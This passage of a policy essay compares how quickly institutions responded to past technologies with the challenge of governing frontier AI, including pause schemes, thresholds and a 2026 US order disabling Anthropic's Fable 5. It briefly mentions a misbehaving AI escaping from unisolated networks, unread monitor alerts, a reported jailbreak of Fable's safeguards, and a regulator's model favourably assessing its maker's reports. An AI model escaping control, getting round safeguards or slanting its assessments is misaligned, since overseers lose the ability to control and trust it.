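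The feared infections never occurred, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. This is the best example of the reversible steps that gradualists recommend, because officials started with strict rules, gathered evidence and then loosened them. Loosening them was easier because the early rules were conditions on grants, which an agency can rewrite. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none, and a statute would probably have been harder to loosen.

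The parallel with AI has limits. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) mentions a study that found the worries at Asilomar similar to those about AI, since both concerned new risks that were hard to reason about. But the biologists could weaken their bacteria and keep them in a sealed room, and the bacteria did not try to escape. The biologists also had less money at stake in 1974, before there was much of a biotechnology industry.

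A later case in the same field went less well. In late 2011 news broke that two research groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, work of a kind that became known as gain-of-function research. The scientists agreed to a voluntary pause in January 2012 but lifted it a year later. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October the White House stopped funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS.

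None of those accidents involved the experiments that lost their funding, but they made it easier to imagine an accident with an altered virus. The government already controlled the grants and needed no new law, yet it took almost three years to act, and did so only after a frightening summer.

The pause lasted until December 2017, when a review procedure for risky projects replaced it. Critics complained that the procedure covered very few projects and that the public could not see its decisions. It also did not cover privately funded work or laboratories abroad. The 38-month pause did not settle the question, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Extra time is useful only if someone is responsible for reaching a decision before the pause ends.

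### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any damage, but the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up because manufacturers could switch to other gases or sell a pump or a roll-on instead.

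CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the rest of the world moved slowly. A convention of March 1985 committed countries to research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were the cause. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had fought restrictions for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

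The most useful feature of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) for a fast-changing subject is that its members can change its limits without a new treaty. Under its current rules, they review the evidence and may then vote to tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. They try for consensus first, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members are notified.

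They used this power quickly. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments agreed on stricter limits in London on 29 June 1990, and these were in force by 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). After another round of tightening, rich countries had to stop using CFCs almost completely by 1996.

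Adding a new chemical to the treaty still requires countries to ratify an amendment. Governments approved one at the same London meeting, and it came into force 25 months later, in August 1992. Changes to the limits on chemicals already covered went through a faster procedure and took eight months. An AI treaty would also have to choose which changes could skip ratification, and new kinds of danger appear more often in AI than new refrigerants do in chemistry.

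Even the fast procedure would be slow for AI. Someone must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it, and another six months pass after the vote, so a change takes at least a year. In a year, a capability that doubled every four months would grow eightfold. The delay was tolerable for the ozone layer because it changes over decades. For the same reason, it has not yet recovered, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to last until around 2066.

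### Automated trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the regulators' explanation. A trader used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other programs began rapidly trading the contracts with each other, volume rose, so the trader's program sold faster.

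An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, too short a time for anyone to call a meeting, and prices began to recover. But a market-wide trading halt introduced in 1988 was not triggered. That late in the afternoon it required a 20% fall, and the Dow was down about 9% at its lowest.

Regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. On 10 June they approved a circuit breaker for individual shares, which halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The final findings came out on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, so the regulators had acted before they finished working out what had happened. Acting early carried little risk because a mistaken halt would delay traders by only five minutes. Five years later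 prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders, which were not mentioned in the 2010 findings.

Anything that required new systems took much longer. A more refined limit on price movements started in April 2013. In July 2012, regulators required the exchanges to build a single record of every order, so that regulators could reconstruct the next crash without months of work. The first firms began reporting to it in 2020.

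On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. It had installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, where old code sent millions of unintended orders. The circuit breakers, which were triggered by sudden swings in a share's price, did not prevent the loss because most of the shares Knight was trading did not move enough. A rule adopted in 2010 required firms to check their own orders automatically, but Knight's checks were inadequate. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody had acted on them.

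Knight's staff had a warning, the authority to stop and a strong financial reason to do so. AI companies that rely on automated monitors could fail in the same way if nobody is responsible for reading the alerts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the 737 MAX looks like a model of quick response. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had the power to order the US grounding immediately.

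The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after its second fatal crash. The first was on 29 October 2018, when a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people after software acting on a faulty sensor's readings repeatedly pushed its nose down. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, while Boeing worked on a fix. That winter the agency estimated that, without the fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying and did not ground them until 135 days after the first crash.

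The FAA could have acted sooner without new legislation. It had the data and an alarming estimate, but judged that the fix would come soon enough. It had also let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the plane, and it was among the last major regulators to ground it. Governments that want AI companies to help assess their own models should consider this precedent.

The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. Airlines flew other planes in the meantime, and the MAX was still worth flying when it returned. If measured AI capabilities doubled every four months, they would double five times while a frontier model was withdrawn for the same period. Its developer would in practice have lost the product, so it would fight a withdrawal order much harder than Boeing fought the grounding.

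### Social media

Social media became dangerous too gradually for anyone to date the change. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. Over the following decade, people accused it and its competitors of spreading lies, helping foreign governments interfere in elections, and harming teenagers' mental health. Researchers still disagree about how large some of these effects are. In the clearest case, United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had helped spread hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar before the army drove hundreds of thousands of them out of the country.

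In 2017, Germany passed a law requiring large platforms to remove illegal posts quickly. The EU proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020 and applied it in full from February 2024. Australia began keeping children under 16 off the main platforms in December 2025, nineteen years after Facebook opened to the general public. In the United States, a 1996 law still protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the constitutional right to free speech limits what Congress can do.

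A handful of companies run most of these platforms, so the delay did not come from having too many companies to regulate. Regulators had no crash to investigate and no agreed way to measure harm. By the time public opinion turned, billions of people and many businesses depended on the platforms, which fits the Collingridge dilemma. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) examines internet governance along with consumer products and energy, and stresses the importance of the early period, when policy is still easy to change.

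### What the quick cases share

Five conditions could explain why some of these responses were quick. In the table below, "harm" means harm the public could see. The last column gives the time from the first warning to the first limit that worked, even if the limit was voluntary or partial.

| Case | Few actors | Visible harm | Existing powers | Cheap substitute | Easy to verify | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
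| Circuit breakers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a short pause | Yes | 5 weeks |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, other planes | Yes | 135 days |
| Atomic energy, US | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not needed | Yes | 1 year from Hiroshima |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No | Yes, through grants | Yes, safer experiments | Partly | 13 months |
| Gain-of-function | Yes | Partly | Yes, through grants | Partly | Partly | 3 years |
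| CFCs | Yes | Not until 1985 | Partly | For some uses | Yes | 4 years, for aerosols |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, underground tests | Only above ground | 9½ years |
| Social media | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No | Unfinished |
| **Frontier AI** | Partly | Partly | In the EU, few in the US | For users only | Mostly no | Open |

The speed of the response in these cases best fits whether someone already had the power to act. In the two quickest cases, a regulator could issue an order without asking a legislature, while in the two slowest nobody could. But officials in the gain-of-function case, and in the months between the two MAX crashes, had enough power and didn't use it. Having few actors cannot be enough for a quick response, since the slow cases had few actors too. Visible harm is not necessary, because the biologists stopped before anybody was hurt.

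A small number of mostly American companies build frontier models, but Chinese developers are close enough behind to matter, and some of them publish their models' weights. Zaidi and Dafoe add that governments owned nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies are advancing AI regardless of what governments do. An order to AI companies must therefore withstand lobbying and lawsuits that General Groves did not face.

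**Visible harm.** The Hugging Face attack frightened specialists and may have influenced some voters, but it killed nobody and produced little television footage. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon does, while AI's accident risks are subtle and can sound far-fetched. In this respect, AI in 2026 resembles gain-of-function research after the laboratory accidents of 2014, when the public had reason to imagine a disaster but had not seen one.

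The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose AI model much as the FAA can ground a plane, but it has far fewer experts than the FAA and no record of using this power. In the United States, where most of the models are, no agency has a clear power to order a developer to stop training.

If a regulator holds back a new model, customers can keep using the old one, just as airlines flew older planes. The developer can't fall back on an older model, because its business depends on having the best one. A government in a race has even less reason to accept an older model. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons become less useful beyond a certain number. Once a country can survive an attack and strike back, more bombs add little, so both superpowers could accept limits. Nobody has found a similar point beyond which more capable AI adds little.

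Some earlier restrictions were easy to verify. Scientists could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, and anyone could see whether a grounded Boeing 737 MAX was flying. Counting data centres is almost as easy, but finding out what their chips are doing is more like checking for underground nuclear tests, which are harder to detect. Inspecting nuclear plants also reveals little else about a country, because the plants are separate from the rest of its economy. AI runs on the same machines that banks, armies and ordinary businesses use, so an inspector might learn about all of them.

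Frontier AI therefore meets none of the five conditions fully, and its profile is closer to nuclear testing in the late 1950s than to the MAX. The weakest conditions are also the ones governments can change. Nobody should want to meet the condition of a visible disaster, but Congress could give an agency the necessary powers in one statute, and engineers can work on verification before a treaty exists.

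### Testing the pattern

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, particularly when the conditions tend to occur together. For example, aviation regulators have strong powers partly because crashes are so visible. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares six AI governance arrangements, notes that its six cases can reveal a pattern but not support a statistical conclusion. The better-designed institutions in its sample also faced smaller gaps in capability, so either the design or the smaller gaps could explain the results.

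Leaded petrol, which is not on the list, provides a modest test. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from the lead compound that oil companies had begun adding to petrol. Newspapers covered the workers' hallucinations in detail, one company controlled the sale of the additive, and chemists knew of alternatives. Several cities banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales, but the federal health service had no power to ban it. After about seven months' study, a committee found no good evidence of danger to the public, and sales resumed in 1926. The United States began phasing lead out in the 1970s and banned it from fuel for road vehicles in 1996.

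That case had few actors, visible harm and a substitute, yet it still took half a century. This supports the view that legal powers matter most. It also shows that choosing famous successes can mislead. Someone who picked lead, asbestos and tobacco instead of airliners and CFCs would conclude that institutions are hopeless.

A list of famous cases can also be biased the other way, by understating how often societies slow technologies down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people hold back valuable technologies all the time without anyone finding it remarkable. Her examples include human cloning, nuclear power and vaccines. American regulators, she writes, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine example also suggests that effective control can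 be a mistake, which a table of response times cannot show.

Near-misses make it hard to judge governance by its outcomes. The fright of the Cuban Missile Crisis led to a test ban, and Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the crisis skilfully. But during it, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and another officer on board talked him out of it. If he had fired, historians might now cite the same leaders and procedures as a catastrophic failure. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly caution that the Baruch Plan is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, so they advise studying how people made decisions instead of relying on how it ended.

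None of these technologies sped up its own development, either. A larger stockpile of bombs, for example, did not help physicists design the next one. At the four-month doubling rate, an AI capability would grow by about a fifth in the five weeks it took to introduce the circuit breakers, slightly more than double in the 135 days it took to ground the MAX, and increase about 500-fold in the three years between the first warning about recombinant DNA and the NIH guidelines. If AI progress accelerated, only a response as fast as the circuit breakers might still arrive in time.

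Biologists stopped risky recombinant DNA experiments before debating the rules for them. Regulators likewise reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX while it was grounded. In both cases, a slow and careful process worked because the dangerous activity had already stopped. Advocates of pacing want to halt the danger from AI first in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such comparisons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that no analogy captures AI perfectly but relies mainly on nuclear weapons, partly because using several analogies would fragment the argument. That reason may suit a short paper, but it is a poor one for choosing a policy, since the nuclear cases suggest that agreements take a decade or more and the financial ones suggest weeks. Hatz gives a better defence of the nuclear comparison. She finds that many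 writers use nuclear history for purposes that do not require AI to be similar, such as learning why a measure would fail or getting people to discuss an ambitious idea at all. If inspections worked for uranium because it is rare and detectable, designers of an AI treaty can see that they need to work on how to inspect software, which is neither.

### Two readings of the record

An optimist can argue that institutions act quickly when the people running them are frightened. Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress had created a new agency and great powers were seriously discussing whether to hand atomic weapons to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy if a technology is spectacular enough and people already feel that ordinary politics has failed. On this view, AI regulation looks slow in 2026 because most politicians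 are not yet afraid, and once they are, measures that have been delayed for years could pass in weeks.

A pessimist can say that institutions act effectively only after harm, and that they could learn from past harm only because it was survivable. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after 346 people had died, and the nuclear test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, which might have killed millions. If the first serious AI accident cannot be undone, nobody will be able to write better rules afterwards. Fear can also push governments in the wrong direction, as when the bombing of Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb programme.

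Both the biologists and the American officials who banned CFCs from spray cans acted on dangers that nobody had observed, so the strict form of the pessimistic reading is false. But in both cases, the people who were worried could act themselves or had authority over those who could. Berg's committee asked scientists to give up experiments that many of them understood to be risky, and American regulators could give orders to American manufacturers. People who warned of harm that wasn't yet visible achieved much less when they had to persuade a rival, as Bohr found in 1944.

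This suggests that AI companies and their own governments could act on a warning alone, if they took it seriously. An agreement between the United States and China is more likely to need either a serious scare or a rule that each side can check without trusting the other, and the test ban needed both.

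## Deciding in advance and deciding faster

The main reply to people who call deliberation too slow is that a legislature can debate the rules before the danger appears, leaving only a quick order for later. Parliament may need two years to decide when a company must stop its research, but once it has decided, an order to stop can take effect within weeks. The biologists of 1974 did the reverse, stopping their riskiest experiments first and debating the rules afterwards.

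Suppose a town beside a river makes such a plan during a dry summer. The mayor must evacuate the three lowest streets if the gauge at the bridge reaches four metres, and her order lapses after 48 hours unless she renews it. When the river rises one night, nobody has to debate whether four metres is dangerous.

The plan has an indicator (the gauge), a threshold (four metres), a measure (clearing the streets), someone bound to act (the mayor) and an end date. Without the threshold, officials would argue about the gauge while the water rose. If the mayor were allowed but not obliged to act, she might wait for one more reading, as American aviation officials waited after the first 737 MAX crash. Without an end date, residents would depend on her goodwill to be allowed home. AI companies' if-then commitments often include an indicator, a threshold and a measure, but let the company change its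 mind.

### From a reported figure to an order

Suppose Congress wants to limit the automation of AI research. One possible indicator is the share of a company's research that AI leads, which Anthropic put at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. The law could set the threshold at 50%.

For 90 days, a company that crossed the threshold would have to stop using newly trained models for AI research and could not add agents to that work. The head of a named agency would have to issue the order within three days of outside evaluators confirming the figure. The order would lapse after 90 days unless the company's monitoring still failed a published list of tests. The agency could renew the order once, and only Congress could renew it after that.

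This table compares the slowest case under such a law with a legislature that starts writing a bill when it sees the figure. The times for the advance order are assumptions, while those for the new law follow California's SB 53, one of the quickest AI laws so far.

| Stage | Advance order | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next monthly figure | 30 days | 30 days |
| Company reports it | 7 days | 7 days |
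| Evaluators check it | 14 days | – |
| Decision | 3 days | 9 months |
| Time to comply | 7 days | 3 months |
| Total | 61 days | about 13 months |
| Growth of a capability that doubles every four months | 1.4-fold | about 10-fold |

The evaluators' 14 days are optimistic, since METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to answer one question. If the evaluators took 11 weeks here, the order would take about four months and the capability would double. A law that stops research would also probably take longer to pass than SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

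Congress would still need time to pass the law that creates the order, but only once. Each later response would take two months instead of a year.

It might also choose a threshold that companies had already crossed. If Anthropic's share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 50% in about February 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first and then quickly, and an S-curve through the same two figures passes 50% in October 2026.

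Even 61 days could be too long in an intelligence explosion. If the capability doubled every month, it would grow fourfold before the order took effect. The law could save some of that time by making the restriction start as soon as the company reported the figure and stay in force unless an official lifted it. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically, but a false alarm here might delay a company's work by weeks.

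Companies could also game the indicator. If an agent did all the work and an employee typed one instruction halfway through, the company might classify the project as led by a human. Evaluators would need a second figure that is harder to manipulate, such as how quickly the company's unreleased models are improving.

### What governments could prepare

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures of this kind beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges.

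Their most urgent proposal is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures companies must report. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting figures that would show an explosion starting, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of improvement in algorithms. They also want to know how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. With that information, economists could better estimate whether the feedback loop will sustain itself.

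Another group of proposals would let governments slow the loop. A government could require a company to have working monitors before it continues, or limit how fast capabilities may increase. Officials, companies and data centre operators could agree in advance on how to pause particular research jobs without shutting down a whole data centre. Companies might have to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection, so that a misbehaving AI system could not escape. Chan and colleagues also want rival governments to clarify how they would respond if another country suddenly scaled up its automated research, and to rehearse this in war games.

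They also recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI. Such plans matter most where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. If a government waits for the virus before arranging the factories, the vaccine will be late however quickly AI designs it.

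None of these proposals specifies a threshold or names an official who must act. They list things for legislators to decide, and much of the difficult bargaining would come afterwards.

### Which problems can wait

More capable AI might solve many of these problems better than people can, which is a reason to leave some of them until it arrives. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems but argue that governments cannot postpone them all, even if the AI turns out to be trustworthy.

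Some challenges will arrive before AI that can solve them. For others, the chance to act will have passed by the time such AI exists. For example, an agreement to share power after the arrival of human-level AI may be possible only while nobody knows who will hold that power. Once one country or company is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. Early decisions can also set precedents, and slow institutions take years to reform.

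The two therefore recommend starting now on safeguards against concentrated power, such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. They also want early work on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space, even though these subjects seem the easiest to postpone. Whoever claims an asteroid first, for example, may set the rule for everybody else.

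By the same reasoning, a government can leave a problem for later if it will arise late and nobody gains a lasting advantage in the meantime. Pricing medicines that AI has yet to invent may be one such problem. Waiting is still risky, because it assumes that the AI will be trustworthy and that its owners will let the public use it.

### Coordinated pausing

An early design for advance decisions came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, in September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

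1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and add safeguards.
5. They resume once they meet certain safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would restrict access to similar models that customers already use. They would also stop publishing related research so that others could not quickly build the same thing. Developers cannot restrict access to a model once they have published its weights, so under the scheme they would not publish the weights of frontier models.

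Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get AI developers to pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed, or obey a law that made testing and pausing compulsory. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

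That survey left the word "sufficiently" undefined, and so does the scheme. Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the most important parts of their design and one of the hardest to define. Developers will keep stopping unnecessarily if the threshold is too low, and a dangerous model will pass if it is too high. They also don't specify which models count as "similar", so a rival whose model has a different architecture could say that the failure did not concern it.

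The events of 2026 resembled the first two steps more than the third. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work after their own incidents, but no shared rule required other developers to stop. An agreement to stop might also have broken competition law, as the two researchers had foreseen. They suggested that a third party could notify the developers, which would avoid some of this difficulty.

### Outdated thresholds and withdrawn promises

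Lawmakers have often used training compute, the number of mathematical operations used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. It is easy to count, and developers can estimate it before training begins. President Biden's 2023 order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California and New York later used the same number.

The number stays fixed while methods improve. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 with

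10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

operations three years later. That would fall below even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. By the same estimates, the computing power in the largest training runs grows four- or fivefold a year, or 64- to 125-fold in three years. The threshold therefore starts to cover models well behind the frontier while missing others as capable as the ones that first worried lawmakers.

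A law can let an official change a numerical threshold, or make the threshold expire unless someone reviews it. It can also use a capability as the threshold, though companies and assessors may disagree about whether a model has reached it, as Anthropic and METR did over automated research.

A company can also change its own promise. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outstripped its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports, like the ones METR later reviewed.

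Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It said tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and no company could achieve some of the strictest security measures alone.

These are serious reasons, but the risk of losing to a competitor was just as foreseeable in 2023. A company is most likely to need a promise to pause when it is in a close race, which is when Anthropic decided it could not keep one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If several companies write such exceptions, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their commitments.

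Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model anyway. The company's managers appear to have mattered more than the wording of its policy. Outsiders who want to rely on a commitment therefore need one that managers cannot withdraw, such as a contract with penalties or a law.

### Who switched off Claude Fable 5

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it complied by disabling both models for everyone.

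Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The department used its power over exports, which rests on a law Congress passed in 2018. Officials can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, without consulting the public first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the office responsible, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the letter or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

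The department used standing authority, so no legislature had to meet, and its letter came only days after Anthropic had released the models. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the authority stretched this far. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never receives the model, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, although the ban covered foreigners from everywhere.

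Rozenshtein points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew it a week later.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Trump's former adviser David Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*).

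The government and Anthropic spent the next two weeks investigating. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same, including much smaller ones. Anthropic still added a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* adds that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

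A defender of the order can say that a precaution requires acting first and investigating afterwards. If Sacks had been right, 18 days without one model would have been a minor loss. The government also obtained better safeguards and a promise of early access to some future models. But the order also had drawbacks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems.

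The order lacked most of what a good advance decision needs. There was a measure and an official who could impose it, but no threshold had been published and nobody was obliged to act. The order ended when the two sides reached a deal. Other developers could not tell what would lead to a similar letter. OpenAI soon limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

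Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, so a developer might reasonably conclude that the system was no longer voluntary.

### Keeping emergency powers in check

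Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favourite. The Fable order instead restricted one company, Anthropic, while its competitors continued. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to drop the company.

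Officials may have believed Amazon's warning, so this does not prove that they acted out of hostility. But without a published standard, outsiders have no good way to tell a precaution from a punishment. Only days earlier, Amodei had asked for a power to block dangerous models, along with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but Anthropic was blocked without that protection.

Congress could provide the protection by publishing the test beforehand, applying it to every frontier company, and requiring officials to give written reasons that a court can review quickly. Some reasons would have to stay secret because describing a jailbreak can help people use it, but a judge could read them in private.

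An end date protects people only if someone other than the official using the power has to approve an extension. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 every year for decades. Congress can end an emergency, but since a 1983 Supreme Court decision it has needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An AI order that lapsed unless Congress voted to keep it would be harder to abuse, but a deadlocked Congress might let a necessary order expire.

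The Fable case also shows how poorly a power created for another purpose can suit AI. Commerce could remove a product from the market in an evening. But export law concerns what reaches foreigners, so the letter could not stop American employees from using both models for automated research on their successors. Rozenshtein warns that such controls can also shut out some of the researchers a company needs to fix a security problem.

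### Using AI to deliberate faster

Even with good advance plans, some dangers will be new, and institutions will have to decide about them quickly. AI might help by summarising evidence, drafting rules and finding positions that people who disagree can accept.

The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024. People in Britain, in small groups, each wrote down an opinion on political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement that did best in a simulated vote. Members then criticised it, and the system wrote a new version.

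More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement among members also rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. An online citizens' assembly with about 200 people produced similar results.

The mediators were other participants, who were paid more if they did well, so the comparison shows little about professional mediators. A 56% preference is also only modestly above an even split. The machine did not check whether people's claims were true, and agreement on a false claim would be a bad basis for a law. Participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, but a company that stands to lose billions from a clause may hold its position even if a machine summarises its objection fairly.

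Newer trials have been larger or closer to real government, but less rigorous. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on them online more than a million times. Google's software sorted the results. The trial shows that AI can organise a very large consultation, but without a comparison group it can't show whether AI leads to better decisions.

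The same year, the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The government said the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials had, and estimated that using such tools for every consultation could save 75,000 days of work a year. The estimate comes from the department that built the tool, but officials can check a sample of the sorted responses by hand.

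ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its chief lawyer expected a first draft in about 20 minutes. But writing the first draft is usually not the slowest part of making a rule. An agency still has to gather evidence, invite comments and defend the result in court, where judges can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection. Opponents can also use AI to write thousands of plausible objections that officials must read.

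AI would therefore shorten some parts of the response time much more than others. If drafting and sorting comments took four months of a 12-month process and AI did both in a week, the process would still take more than eight months. Congress would have to change the remaining steps, and some of them protect people from careless rules.

Governments have also been slow to adopt AI. In a survey for Britain's National Audit Office in autumn 2023, 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered had deployed it, usually for one or two purposes. Many more will have deployed it since, but access alone does not make an office faster. Britain's trade department gave staff Microsoft's AI assistant for three months in late 2024 and found no firm evidence that it had raised productivity. The Centre for Future Generations thinks governments also need more technical experts throughout their institutions, and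 forecasts specific enough to guide decisions.

### Depending on the companies they regulate

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that governments build and test AI decision-making tools before an intelligence explosion, so that officials are already used to them. But officials could also come to depend on these tools, and a government that uses AI to regulate AI will probably buy it from the companies it regulates.

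Suppose an agency uses a company's model to read that company's safety reports. The model might assess the reports too favorably, because of its training or because somebody tampered with it. If the agency's staff no longer read the reports themselves, they may not notice. And if the agency finds that the model is dangerous and orders the company to withdraw it, the agency's own work stops too, so officials might hesitate to sign the order.

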